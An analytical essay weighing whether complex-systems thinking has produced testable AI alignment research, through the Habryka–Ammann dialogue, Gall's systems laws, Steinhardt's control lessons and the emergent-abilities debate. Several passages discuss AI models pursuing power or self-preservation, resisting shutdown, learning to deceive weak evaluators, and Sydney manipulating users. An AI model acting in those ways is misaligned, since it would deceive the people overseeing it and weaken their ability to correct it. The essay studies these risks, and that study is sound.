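# Complex-systems thinking in AI alignment: usable research or general lessons?

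## What the complex-systems view claims and what its critics ask for

AI alignment is the part of AI safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Most of these systems are neural networks, which are very large collections of simple connected computing units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the network does well on its data. Engineers choose the procedure and the data but do not specify what the network will learn, and after training they often cannot tell from the weights why it behaves as it does.

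Since 2022 some safety researchers have argued that neural networks, the companies that develop them and the societies that use them are all complex systems, and that people who work on safety should treat them that way. This is the complex-systems framing. Its critics mostly accept that a neural network is complex in the relevant sense, but they doubt that saying so helps anyone predict what a network will do or make it safer.

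### Four terms

In 1962 Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher, defined a complex system as one "made up of a large number of parts that interact in a non-simple ...". This literature still uses his definition. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025), which proposes principles for policymakers on the premise that AI systems are complex, quotes it at the start. Even someone who knows the parts of such a system and the laws of their interaction finds it hard to work out what the whole will do. In a city, for example, traffic, rents and neighborhoods depend on how millions of people react to one another, and someone who interviewed the residents one at a time could not work these out.

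Emergence occurs when a system shows behavior that its parts do not show alone. A flock of starlings, for example, forms large, structured patterns in the air that no single starling forms by itself. In a feedback loop, the result of a process influences that same process. During an asset bubble, for example, a rising price leads more investors to buy in the hope of further rises, which pushes the price up again until the bubble bursts.

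Reductionism explains a whole by taking it apart and studying the pieces separately. *Introduction to Complex Systems*, a textbook unit, uses a toaster as an example of where this works. A toaster has few components in a rigid arrangement, so pressing the lever sets off the same chain of events every time. The unit's intermediate case is a bottle of water, which has too many molecules to track, but statistics can still give its temperature and pressure. Complex systems are supposed to be unsuited to both methods, because they have too many interacting parts for reductionism and those parts depend on one another too much for simple averaging.

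Simon claims only that getting from the parts to the whole is hard, and he leaves open that it might be possible with patient work.

### The claim of 2022

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Thomas Woodside went further in 2022, in the third post of a series on what they called pragmatic AI safety. In their view, breaking a complex system into parts and analyzing the parts cannot give a good explanation of the whole, because the act of separation distorts the thing under study. They pointed to safety engineering, where, they wrote, many industries have stopped looking for the single root cause of an accident and look instead at the many factors that contributed to it, including budgets, deadlines and the general attitude to safety in an organization. And they listed features that make deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) a member of the same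 family as power grids, ant colonies and brains:

- Functions are highly distributed. A network stores pieces of a concept redundantly, over many units.
- The connections are numerous, individually weak and nonlinear, so that their effects do not simply add up.
- The network organizes itself. Training pushes down an error score, and the internal arrangement follows from that without a designer.
- Models adapt. Some pick up a new task from a few examples, and some go on learning while in use.
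- There are feedback loops, as when a program trains by playing against itself, or when a system's outputs change the data that it later receives.
- The structure scales. Performance improves with size in a simple and consistent way, which researchers describe by formulas known as scaling laws.
- Capabilities emerge. Abilities that nobody planned appear as models grow.

On this basis, Hendrycks and Woodside called complex systems a "predictive—not just explanatory" model for AI safety. They reasoned that because deep networks share the features of other complex systems, we should expect them to show behaviors that many of those systems show, even before anyone has observed those behaviors in deep networks. They supported this with a set of general laws about systems, and argued that several established concepts in AI safety were special cases of those laws.

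That kind of argument can be good, but the list of features is not yet enough to make it, because it shows only that a system belongs to the class of complex systems. Predicting a behavior from this also requires knowing how reliably other complex systems show it and which shared feature produces it, since an ant colony and a power grid differ in many ways. Showing that a known safety concept fits an older general law explains the concept but does not derive it in advance, and the framing was supposed to go beyond explanation.

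The claim has not softened much since. In *Complex Systems*, a chapter of his textbook on AI safety, Hendrycks (2024) again classes AI systems and the societies around them as complex systems, and holds that such systems can't be understood by examining their components in isolation. Readers of the 2022 post had already challenged this. One argued that reductionism handles nonlinear systems well if the modeler uses statistics, differential equations and repeated simulation, as epidemiologists do when they model an epidemic from individual infections. The same reader had hoped for something more concrete, such as a way to apply mathematical stability analysis to different AI designs, but found advice on how to run a research community.

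### "Where are the wins?"

The best record of the disagreement is a written dialogue between Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, and Nora Ammann of PIBBSS, a program that brings ideas from the study of natural and social systems into alignment research. Ammann published it on LessWrong on December 2, 2023, as *Complex systems research as a field (and its relevance to AI Alignment)*. Habryka opened by saying he had a strong prior that this type of thinking "is usually a trap". He said he had worked hard several times to understand a complex-systems author and concluded that the work had no substance.

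Habryka asked, "Where are the wins?" He wanted a success story for the methodology and could not think of one. He also could not find the ratchet that complex-systems research was using, by which he meant a mechanism that lets each result settle something so that the next person can start from there. Experimental sciences have a shared notion of experiment and statistical test that does this, and mathematicians have a shared notion of proof.

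Ammann immediately agreed that much of the work labelled complex-systems research had little substance, and she would not defend it as a field. But she thought the better work had a common method, which was to apply mathematical models from network science, dynamical systems and control theory to different subjects. Habryka liked the idea of a field defined by its methods rather than its subject matter, but he still wanted to know what the methods had achieved.

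Ammann's main example was complexity economics. Standard models often assume that people are rational and all alike, and that markets settle into equilibrium. Complexity economists drop those assumptions and simulate people who learn, differ from one another and never quite settle. Ammann said this had given them some success with financial crises, but that she would need to read up on exactly what they had shown. Habryka replied that it sounded "like a cool thing to do" and asked whether it had worked.

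Habryka then went looking and found the economic complexity index, which César Hidalgo and Ricardo Hausmann introduced. It scores a country by the range of products it exports and by how few other countries export them. According to the Wikipedia article that Habryka quoted, its ability to predict growth in income per head is 5 to 20 times larger than that of the World Bank's governance measure, the World Economic Forum's competitiveness index or standard measures of education and skill. Habryka first guessed that the result was "fake somehow", and that something as plain as a country's past growth would predict better. In a short search, he found no debunking, but he did find a favorable article from Our World in Data, a research site he trusted. He conceded that there was "something more real here" than he had thought.

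That was a small, partial concession. Failing to find a refutation in a few minutes is weak evidence, and neither of them checked the comparison Habryka had asked for, which was with past growth. Still, the index is the right kind of example because it produces numbers that other people can compute and that can turn out wrong.

Researchers often hold a system's environment fixed to find out which differences inside the system matter. Ammann also argued that this is sensible, but that researchers go wrong when they later forget having done so and conclude that everything of interest happens inside the system. She argued that the complex-systems lens is better at keeping the interaction between agent and environment in view. This is a serious point for AI, since a model that behaves well alone in a test may behave differently among users and other models that respond to it.

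The two then spent a good part of the dialogue on an extreme case of such interaction, in which a theory changes the thing it describes. A World Bank forecast, for example, can move investment into the country it describes. Habryka granted that this happens but doubted that it matters much in economics, where supply and demand behave the same way whether or not people have heard of them. He thought Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, was a better example, because chipmakers had set their internal targets by it. Ammann expected larger effects over decades. They agreed in the end that analyzing this circularity would usually not justify the extra complication in a model. Ammann described the test both were in effect using, which was to weigh the predictive power a complication adds against the extra work it requires.

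Habryka said that he could think of hardly any recent work in this area that had been useful to him. Ammann partly agreed and wished she could point to more. Her examples for AI, which she presented as research directions rather than findings, were the dynamics of many interacting language models, accounts of agency and deception that would let researchers recognize them at unfamiliar scales, "messy" AI risk scenarios with many actors, and hierarchical agency (agents composed of other agents, such as firms). She credited the work on hierarchical agency partly to the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Daniel Filan (2024) introduced Kulveit, the group's co-founder, as working on the mathematics of systems composed of both humans and AIs.

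Ammann offered one explanation for the shortage. Once an unorthodox approach succeeds, the mainstream absorbs it and people stop recognizing where it came from, so only the failures keep the label. This surely happens sometimes, but the same argument could excuse any unproductive field, so it needs named and dated examples to be convincing. She did not rely on it heavily. She said there were fewer visible successes than her view would have predicted, and that she had somewhat lowered her estimate of the approach's promise as a result.

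Another defense is that Habryka was looking in the wrong place. In *All of Jan Kulveit's Comments + Replies*, Kulveit pointed a questioner to his own group, PIBBSS and the AI Objectives Institute, and said little such work appears on LessWrong because the forum is "an unfavorable environment for this line of thinking". If he is right, a regular LessWrong reader would undercount the work. Avoiding that means reviewing it case by case, wherever it appeared.

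### Physics under another name?

The most substantial defense came from a commenter on the dialogue, who argued that physics has traditionally expanded in scale, from everyday objects to the very small, the very large and the very energetic. Physicists claim to understand the building blocks of matter, but this doesn't mean that anyone can predict what happens when many of them interact in nontrivial ways. Complex-systems science takes up that problem by applying the physicist's way of thinking to collections of interacting things. Certain pieces of mathematics recur in this work, including network theory, statistical mechanics (which derives the bulk behavior of matter from its particles) and the theory of phase transitions (abrupt changes of state such as freezing).

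The commenter blamed academic habit for the field's separate name. Departments sort research by subject, and a physicist who studies markets instead of electrons may struggle to keep a job in physics. Several of the field's best-known figures, including Albert-László Barabási, Stefan Thurner and Doyne Farmer, trained as physicists. The field also differs from pure mathematics in taste. Barabási became famous by studying real networks such as the internet, which a pure mathematician might have found distasteful because it is just one particular graph with no neat theorems attached. On this view, AI safety would benefit from combining the physicist's ambition to find theories that generalize with a willingness to study messy real objects.

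This is a decent answer to the question about the ratchet, because it means the field has the same one as physics. But if complex-systems science is physics applied to unusual objects, nobody can show what it contributes beyond physics, a drawback the commenter openly accepted.

Not everyone in the thread recognized the field from this description. Another participant quoted David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, the best-known center of complexity research, who defines complex systems as those that "internally encode the world in which they live". By this definition, brains and computers are complex but hurricanes are not. Garrett Baker (2024), in *On Complexity Science*, described a long love-hate relationship with the field, whose members would never tell him simply what it was about. A neural network is complex under either definition, so the dispute does not affect the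 claim that AI systems are complex, but it does make it harder to say which tools and expectations come with that claim.

### Two programs for comparison

Most research programs seem to have few successes when someone asks for them, so it would be unfair to judge the complex-systems framing without comparing it to two other styles of research on neural networks.

Researchers in the physics-style program look for a few general quantities and laws that predict how networks learn or behave. They ignore most of the detail inside a network, much as a gas law leaves out individual molecules. Scaling laws are one example. A researcher measures the error of several small networks, fits a curve that relates error to size and data, and uses it to predict the error of a network that nobody has trained yet. This work clearly overlaps with the complex-systems framing, and Hendrycks and Woodside counted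 scaling laws among the signs of complexity. But they cited the laws as already known, so the framing can't be credited with their discovery.

The biology-style program dissects particular trained networks and describes their parts and mechanisms. Much of it is called mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behavior by the features and circuits inside it. A feature is a pattern in the network's internal activity that corresponds to something recognizable, such as a place name, and a circuit is a set of connected features that together carry out a step of the computation. Researchers can test whether a circuit does a certain job by disabling it and checking whether the job still gets done. These findings may hold for only one network, as an anatomical finding may hold for only one species. The program could also undermine the strong version of the 2022 claim, because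 if taking networks apart regularly yields good explanations of what they do, then reductionism was enough more often than Hendrycks and Woodside allowed.

### The four questions

The complaints and replies above reduce to four questions that one can ask of any piece of research, in all three styles:

1. Did the framing cause the work?
2. Did it predict something that could have failed?
3. Did it give a method that others can use?
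4. Did it do better than the alternatives?

Causation comes first because a result can be described in complex-systems language without owing anything to complex-systems ideas. Ammann, for example, says that in her own practice she becomes interested in a phenomenon, finds work on it that she considers productive, and then notices that much of this work could be labeled complex-systems research. Petter Holme, a network scientist, makes a similar complaint in *Surviving the complexity winter* (2024). He writes that the programs of recent complex-systems conferences are full of studies of language models that he regards as "cool science, but hardly complexity science". Counting every such study as a success would make the framing look very fruitful even if it had contributed nothing to them.

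Critics can also make the opposite error, excluding every success from the complex-systems view and then concluding that it has none. Habryka said he had been helped by Eliezer Yudkowsky's use of evolution as an analogy for AI alignment and by Steven Byrnes's use of neuroscience. Both study intelligence in natural systems, which is close to what Ammann was recommending. Habryka felt that they were somehow separate, but admitted that he might be gerrymandering.

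So the evidence has to come from the history of each piece of work. An author's stated motive helps, although authors write their introductions after they have their results. Stronger evidence would be a step in the method that came from complex-systems research and that the work could not have succeeded without. The evidence would be stronger still if other people, working on the same problem at the same time without the framing, failed to reach the result. Representation engineering, which reads and changes a model's behavior through patterns across many of its internal activations, needs this kind of check because its vocabulary would fit the framing whatever its origins. The framing's contribution may also be a matter of degree. A commenter on the dialogue who was sympathetic to complexity economics could not say how much of the new economics "would have happened anyway", but thought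 that complexity economists had played a key part in arguing for it.

The question about prediction distinguishes research from good advice. *Conclusion*, the last unit of the textbook's chapter on complex systems, teaches that AI safety is a "wicked problem" that needs continuing effort and flexible strategies and has no single solution. That may well be right, but it is hard to imagine an observation that would count against it. *Complex systems are hard to control* warns that deep networks raise difficulties that standard engineering does not address. This is closer to a testable claim, since researchers can ask what those difficulties are and look for them. Complexity does not rule out prediction. Planners can forecast how busy a city's roads will be at eight in the morning, though not which cars will be on them. Complexity changes the level of detail at which a forecast is reasonable,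 and anyone who claims that a framing is predictive should be able to specify that level.

Critics who ask for a usable method are asking for Habryka's ratchet. Even when a maxim is true and an experienced person applies it well, the next researcher may not be able to use it and get the same answer. Researchers can pass a measurement, an equation or a piece of software directly to one another, which they can't do with good judgment.

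The question people most often skip is how a method compares with its alternatives. Habryka suspected that even if the economic index predicted growth, a country's past growth might predict it better. A simpler model that does equally well is preferable, by Ammann's own account of the drawbacks of complications. One participant in the thread wanted a systematic comparison, with several methods implemented in the same computational environment and applied to the same problem, and with criteria for judging the answers agreed beforehand. Another replied that they would be keen to see this done for questions of AI risk.

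## The systems laws of 2022 and the control lessons of 2023

Hendrycks and Woodside took most of their general laws about systems from *The Systems Bible*, which the American pediatrician John Gall first published in 1975 as *General Systemantics*. Gall worked from anecdotes about governments, railways and the post office, and he wrote with heavy irony. *Library Journal* reviewed the book as humor, while a reviewer for a safety professionals' journal found it full of insights. His laws may still be true, but he did not fit them to data, so anyone who wants to apply them to neural networks has to check them there.

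Hendrycks and Woodside also chose their laws from a long list. Two of Gall's other laws say that systems tend to lose basic functions as they grow and that larger systems turn out less varied products. Neither appears in the 2022 post, and language models have on the whole gained functions as they grew. Hendrycks and Woodside called their list "highly simplified lessons" and did not claim it was complete. Still, the selection weakens their claim that the framing is predictive, because someone who already knows how networks behave can find laws that match most of that behavior in a book like Gall's, and nobody has counted the laws that don't match.

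### Seven laws and what would count against them

Researchers can test two of the seven laws more or less as they stand. One is that people usually cannot examine a complex system's structure and predict how it will fail. Hendrycks and Woodside inferred from this that inspecting a neural network's weights or reasoning at a whiteboard will not reveal all the ways it can fail. To test the law fairly, experimenters could give researchers a network's weights without letting them run it, record the failures they predict, and then run it. If the researchers regularly predicted the serious failures, the law would be wrong for neural networks.

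One small result goes against the law. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the network design behind most language models, can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. Anyone who knows that minimum can predict that a transformer with fewer layers will fail. But the problem is artificial, and the word "ordinarily" in the law allows exceptions, so whether the law holds depends on how common such cases are.

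Gall's best-known law is that a complex system that works has invariably evolved from a simple system that worked. Hendrycks and Woodside concluded that researchers should make today's simpler models safe and then scale them up carefully. They added that someone who can't align the simple version of a system is unlikely to align the complex one. At least one technique has failed on small models and worked on large ones, which counts against this view. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects results on instruction tuning, in which developers train a model further on tasks phrased as instructions so that it learns to do what a user asks. In one set of experiments, this hurt models with 8 billion or fewer parameters (a network's adjustable numbers, chiefly its weights) and helped only in models roughly ten times as large. Researchers who had tried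 it only on the small models would probably have dropped it. Another group soon got the same behavior from smaller models of a different design, so size was not the only factor.

The meaning of "evolved" is also unclear here. Developers usually train each larger model from random weights, so they carry over only a recipe from the small model, and that recipe may not produce a safe large one. Hendrycks accepts this in his textbook, the AI Safety Book, warning that new behaviors can "switch on" as a system grows. He still makes the weaker claim that scaling up a safe small system is more likely to succeed than building a large one from scratch.

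Four more laws need sharper wording before anyone can test them. One says that systems develop goals of their own the instant they come into being. Hendrycks and Woodside's example for AI was instrumental goals, such as staying in operation or gaining power, which help with almost any other goal. Taken literally, the law is false for neural networks, because a newly created network has random weights and does nothing that looks like pursuing a goal. A usable version would name a behavior and a setting. For example, researchers could measure how often an agent accepts shutdown when that would stop it from finishing its task, and how often it does when shutdown makes no difference to the task. If the rates were equal, the law would have failed in that setting. Measurements of goal drift, an agent's gradual departure from the goal it was given, are a related attempt to make the law precise.

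Another of Gall's laws is that the goals of a system's parts come before the goal of the whole, as when a department gains power and turns a company toward its own ends. Hendrycks and Woodside connected this with mesa-optimization, in which training produces a model that itself searches for ways to reach some goal, possibly not the one that training rewarded. They wrote that systems theory had predicted this in more general terms for decades. That claim is generous to systems theory, because nobody has specified which parts of a network correspond to departments, and in mesa-optimization the whole model may be doing the searching. A testable version would have to identify a component, explain how to read its goal from its activity, and predict when that goal will override the goal of the whole. Networks whose internal goals kept matching the training goal in unfamiliar situations would count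 against it.

Hendrycks and Woodside credited Gilb with the law that any system that depends on human reliability is unreliable. They took it as a reason not to rely heavily on human feedback and to look for a more reliable alternative, perhaps oversight by other AI systems. The law as worded can't be disproved, because every system fails sometimes. If "unreliable" meant failing more often than a stated rate, the law could be tested, and commercial aviation, which depends on pilots and controllers, would be a counterexample at most rates. Judging the advice requires comparing how often human and AI overseers miss bad actions from the same set. Gall's laws don't show in advance which would miss fewer, because if they hold, the AI overseers will have goals of their own.

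The law that a large system does not behave like the small one it grew from also needs precise wording. Researchers have tested it more than the other laws, and the emergent-abilities dispute below is about a version of it.

The remaining law is that people discover the crucial variables by accident. Hendrycks and Woodside used it to defend tinkering and to cast doubt on research that treats advanced AI as a mathematical object. It may be sensible advice about how to spend research time, but it doesn't seem testable. If a systematic search turned up an important variable, a defender could point to the luck that led someone to search there, or deny that the variable was crucial.

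### The advice to diversify

The same 2022 post contains advice on how the safety field should divide its effort. Hendrycks and Woodside argued that many factors interact to make a complex system safe, so a field should back several lines of research, as investors hold many assets. An individual can specialize, but if the whole field bets on the approach with the highest expected value and that approach fails, the field has nothing left. Their example was reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. They thought safety researchers had spent far too much of their effort on it while the rest of machine learning was moving to other kinds of deep learning. (The example looks less clear-cut now that developers use reinforcement learning heavily to train language models.)

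An interpretability researcher replied that the analogy with finance was mistaken. Investors dislike variance, so they accept a lower expected return to reduce it. Safety researchers want to minimize the probability of catastrophe and have no reason to make sacrifices just to lower variance.

The reply is right about the analogy, as a simple model shows. Suppose that *x*ᵢ researchers work on approach *i* and thereby lower the probability of catastrophe by *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ). The field should divide its researchers among the approaches to maximize the sum of the *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ). Variance is not part of this calculation, and whether to spread out depends on the shape of *f*. If the first 50 people on an approach lower the risk by 4 percentage points and the next 50 by only 1, then 100 people lower it by 8 points when split evenly over two such approaches, and by only 5 when they all join one. But if an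 approach achieves nothing until 100 people have developed it, the even split achieves nothing.

The critic thought that returns in safety research probably rise at first, because doing research alone in a field is very hard, and fall later. Safety is so small compared with machine learning that it wasn't obvious whether returns had started to fall. The critic also thought that alignment work might reduce risk only once it was fully mature, which would favor concentration, and that people differ a lot in what they are good at. The critic still probably agreed that a diverse portfolio is good, because trying several approaches reveals which ones work.

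In the same post, Hendrycks and Woodside made a better argument, that safety factors multiply. If a good outcome requires both a technical solution and a developer willing to use it, work on the solution is wasted where that willingness is close to zero. This can justify spreading effort across factors even for someone who doesn't mind variance. They also wrote that focusing on one factor amounts to setting the others to zero, but a neglected factor normally stays at its current level. Whether to spread effort therefore depends on each factor's current level and on how much another researcher would raise it, and a general theory of complex systems provides neither.

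### Steinhardt's six lessons

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher in whose lab Hendrycks was a PhD student, published the essay *Complex systems are hard to control* in 2023 and credited Hendrycks with much of the thinking. Steinhardt argued that deep networks are complex adaptive systems, whose parts adjust to their environment and to one another, and that simple attempts to control such systems have unintended consequences. For example, a city builds highways to relieve congestion, but the new roads attract so many drivers that congestion gets worse. A park brings in a predator to eat an invasive species, but the predator eats native species too.

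Steinhardt stated at the end of the essay that GPT-4 had produced the examples of complex systems and the reasons they are hard to control, and had worked with him on the lessons for AI. He conceived the argument, wrote the remaining sections and edited the model's text. This limits the examples as evidence, because a language model asked for systems that resist control will supply well-known stories of interventions that backfired. Such stories show how interventions can fail, but they can't show how often, because nobody sampled interventions in general.

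| Lesson | Steinhardt's reason or analogy | What would count against it | Can it be tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put sharp penalties on bad behavior instead of gradual incentives | Low doses of antibiotics let resistant bacteria survive | Models trained first under weak evaluators deceive strong ones no more often than models trained under strong evaluators throughout | Yes |
| Do not build some systems | Synthetic biology has a norm against making certain dangerous organisms | Nothing, until someone gives a criterion for which systems | No |
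| Keep models diverse | Different models can act as checks on one another | Mixed groups stop a misbehaving model no more often than groups of identical copies | Once made precise |
| Avoid positive feedback | Self-improvement and shifts in goals could run away | In a loop named beforehand, each round adds less than the one before | Once made precise |
| Make models safe from pretraining onward | Gall's law that working systems evolve from simpler working ones | Correction after ordinary training does just as well | Yes |
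| Give models limited aims | Financial rules cap the risks that a bank may take | Models that learn to stop at a limit on some tasks ignore limits on new tasks | Yes |

The lesson about penalties is the best developed, because Steinhardt gives a mechanism. A model trained under error-prone evaluators can learn to fool them a little, then get better at it in small steps as they improve. If oversight is good from the start, any successful deception would require a large change in the model's behavior, so training might never reach it. One commenter objected that no oversight is good enough once a model is far more capable than its overseers. If so, the lesson might be of no use for the most capable models, even if it is true.

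Steinhardt added that diversity might make the overall outcome worse if models have different goals, because of economic and selection pressures among them. The caution is fair, but with it, his claim about diversity would fit both good and bad results. A precise version would specify which differences between models matter, such as their data, design or goals, and what outcome they should improve.

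The essay gives mixed evidence on whether the framing produced these ideas. Steinhardt thanked Jared Kaplan for first suggesting limited aims. He also acknowledged that diversification and attention to feedback loops were already common in engineering, though not yet widely used in machine learning. He thought shaping incentives, declining to build, self-regulation and limited aims were less common in engineering, so any contribution from the framing is more likely to be found among those four.

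### The objections and Steinhardt's answer

A commenter who rejected the essay's core claims called the main one weakly circular, because if "complex" partly means hard to understand, it is unsurprising that complex systems are hard to control. Steinhardt's formal definition avoids this problem because it mentions only interacting and adapting parts. But he also named emergence as one of two hallmarks of complex systems, and defined it as behavior that can't easily be reduced to behavior at smaller scales. He then inferred from emergence that the behavior of these systems is hard to predict, so that half of his argument comes close to repeating its premise.

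The objection doesn't apply to the other hallmark, feedback loops, because people can observe a feedback loop without first deciding whether the system is hard to control. Steinhardt gives a good example from the COVID-19 pandemic. People became less cautious when case counts fell and more cautious when they rose. For parts of the pandemic, this kept the average number of people each infected person went on to infect close to one, and many policies had surprisingly little effect. From an explanation like this, a forecaster can learn which number to watch and roughly where it should settle, so the explanation could turn out to be wrong.

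The commenter also complained that most of the examples end after a single intervention. If a city's new highway fills up, planners can try something else, and they learn from each attempt how drivers respond. A system that resists the first attempt to control it may therefore not resist after ten. This objection is strong because developers also test and correct models many times, but it is weaker where one failure would be catastrophic.

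The commenter's third complaint was about modularity, the engineering practice of building a system from separable parts. Steinhardt had argued that modularity is almost impossible to achieve in complex systems, citing the branches of the U.S. government, which had found ways to exceed their original powers. The commenter replied that Steinhardt never considered how much worse things would have been without the separation of powers. Without that comparison, the example shows only that modularity is imperfect. The commenter also took GPT-4's help with the essay as a sign that such models are easy to control. This argument is weaker, because a model that writes what it is asked to write may still behave badly in other situations.

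Steinhardt had expected a different objection, that neural networks don't resemble ecosystems or firms closely enough to share their control problems. He answered that they are alike in at least some ways. Networks often learn redundant copies of the same function, which makes their workings harder to analyze. Researchers overlooked some important behaviors, such as flattering users, until they ran large automated evaluations. Sydney, a chatbot, had tried to convince a user that the year was 2022 and to persuade a journalist to leave his wife.

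He granted one real difference, which is that the parts of an ecosystem or a firm are adaptive agents and neurons are not. He thought the difference was only partial, because agents might form at a level between the neuron and the whole network. He compared such agents to a compulsion in a human brain, which can resist treatment and produce reasons for continuing. People also adapt to a deployed model, and some look for prompts that get around its safeguards.

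The point about users is well supported, but it concerns the system around the network and would hold even if the network were simple. The comparison with compulsions establishes a possibility but gives no estimate of how likely it is. Steinhardt acknowledged that resistance to change and emergent goals, the hardest problems on his list, were not yet common in deep networks, but he expected them in the future. That prediction could have failed, though he gave no date or rate.

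### Does a large model behave like a small one?

According to Gall's law, a large system does not behave like the small one it grew from. This is true of almost anything in some respect. Hendrycks and Woodside made the law more specific by predicting that scaling brings capabilities entirely absent from smaller versions. Their example was deception, which may become a good strategy only once a system is intelligent enough to succeed at it.

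Wei and colleagues gave the idea a definition that others could check. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On their graphs, performance stays near chance up to some scale and then rises well above chance. They adapted their general definition of emergence from a 2022 essay by Steinhardt and traced it to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, so complex-systems thinking did shape their claim. But their data came from experiments that other people had already run, some of them two years earlier, so neither Gall's law nor the new definition predicted the results.

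On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 scored close to zero until it reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² training operations. LaMDA, a Google model, needed 68 billion parameters and about 10²³ operations. On Word in Context, which tests whether a model can judge how a word is used, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be to blame. PaLM, a later model with 540 billion parameters, scored above chance without such a change of design, so the experts who had extrapolated from GPT-3 had looked for the wrong remedy.

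Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that such jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. Suppose an answer consists of five tokens, the small units in which a model writes, and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. If a grader accepts only perfect answers, the model gets credit with probability *p*⁵. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, that score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, while the expected number of wrong tokens, 5(1 − *p*), falls steadily from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. The model's improvement is the same in both cases, and only the grading makes it look sudden. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that he and his colleagues had no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts".

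Wei and colleagues had anticipated some of this, reporting that on six of their tasks the probability that models assigned to the right answer improved with size even while the usual scores stayed flat. But they doubted that grading explained everything, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where partial credit is not the issue. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) strengthens that doubt. It plots partly trained models' scores on two multiple-choice exams against pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Performance rises sharply once the loss falls below a threshold, even on a continuous measure such as the probability given to the correct choice. If the thresholds hold across models, researchers could combine them with scaling laws to forecast when an ability will appear. However, locating the threshold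 for each ability requires a model that has already passed it.

The retrieval problem with its minimum number of layers is another, cleaner counterexample to the claim that the jumps are only a matter of grading. The ability is missing from shallow models and possible in deeper ones, as Wei and colleagues' definition requires. But the example doesn't help Gall much, because someone who understands the mechanism can predict where the change will come. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes that appear together in several continuous measures, including some of the vocabulary a model uses. If that result holds up, some sudden changes are real but don't require a large model.

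A smooth metric may also be of little use for forecasting. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) finds that, on a task in which models unscramble words, the number of token edits separating an answer from the correct one is only weakly related to whether the answer is right. A precise forecast of the edit count would then be little help in predicting correct answers. This matters for safety, where the outcome is often all or nothing. An attack program that is nearly correct may do no damage, and a slightly better model may write one that works. The victim would experience a sudden change even if some underlying probability had risen gradually. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

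Some complexity scientists think that both sides are arguing about the wrong thing. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, hold that emergence requires a new and shorter description of a system that still predicts what it will do. The pressure of water is emergent in this sense, whether or not it appeared suddenly. The three list five conditions, of which at least some should hold:

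- A new internal organization arises as the system grows.
- The system changes rapidly into a new organization, as in a phase transition.
- It forms compressed internal representations and uses them.
- It finds a new internal "alphabet" in which to encode regularities.
- Abilities from one task carry over to different tasks.

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish systems in which simple, nearly identical parts produce complex structure, as in a crystal, from systems that absorb structure from a complex environment. Language models absorb theirs from enormous amounts of text, and training adjusts every weight individually. A new ability might therefore come from the data, with no reorganization of the network. They compare this to a computer program that does nothing useful until its last loop is added, when its performance jumps without any emergence. These cases can look the same in benchmark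 scores, so Krakauer and colleagues want evidence from inside the network. One candidate is a network that was trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello and formed an internal representation of the board. They have reservations about this example too, because another study described that representation as a large "bag of heuristics". They conclude that the evidence for emergent abilities in language models is provocative but incomplete.

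Other writers on emergence are less strict. *Emergence* (2025), an overview that runs from physics to computer science, credits Wei and colleagues with making the comparison to phase transitions "concrete and rigorous". According to Krakauer and colleagues, most of the roughly 100 papers surveyed in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) equate emergence with the sudden appearance of abilities. But the stricter definition is awkward for the complex-systems framing in AI safety. Steinhardt treats emergence as a reason why networks are hard to control, while Krakauer and colleagues think it makes large systems manageable, because the shorter description provides "levers for control and design". To find out whether a network has such a description, they recommend looking at its internal structure, which is close to what the biology-style program does.

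Gall's law is thus a reasonable basis for testing each new model instead of assuming that it will behave like the last one. It does not predict which abilities will appear or at what model size, and Wei and colleagues acknowledged that their own analysis could not either.

### Safety from pretraining onward

Language models first learn to predict text during pretraining, the longest stage of training, and developers then adjust their behavior during fine-tuning. Steinhardt argued that if a pretrained model has unsafe goals, developers should not expect fine-tuning to remove them. He wanted models to learn during pretraining to accept being shut down and to alert people when their own actions might be bad. To test this, researchers could give two otherwise similar models the same safety feedback, one throughout pretraining and the other only afterwards, and see which behaves better on ordinary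 prompts and under attack.

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak et al., 2023) made a comparison of this kind, and Steinhardt cited it as an initial step in the direction he proposed. It scored text automatically for how well it respected preferences such as avoiding insults and personal information, and tested five ways of using the scores during pretraining. The most successful method labeled the training text as good or bad, so that the model learned the difference and users could later ask for the good kind. This led to much less undesirable text than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning with feedback. The result favors Steinhardt's lesson over its obvious alternative, but the models were small, and the experiment measured undesirable text rather than unsafe goals or resistance to shutdown.

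There is little evidence that the complex-systems framing led to the experiment. Korbak and colleagues published it in February 2023, and Steinhardt cites it as existing work in his essay, so the essay can't have prompted it. The 2022 post came earlier and could have influenced it. But Korbak and colleagues thank 26 people for conversations and feedback in the paper's acknowledgments, and Hendrycks and Steinhardt are not among them. This is weak evidence, since people absorb ideas without thanking anyone.

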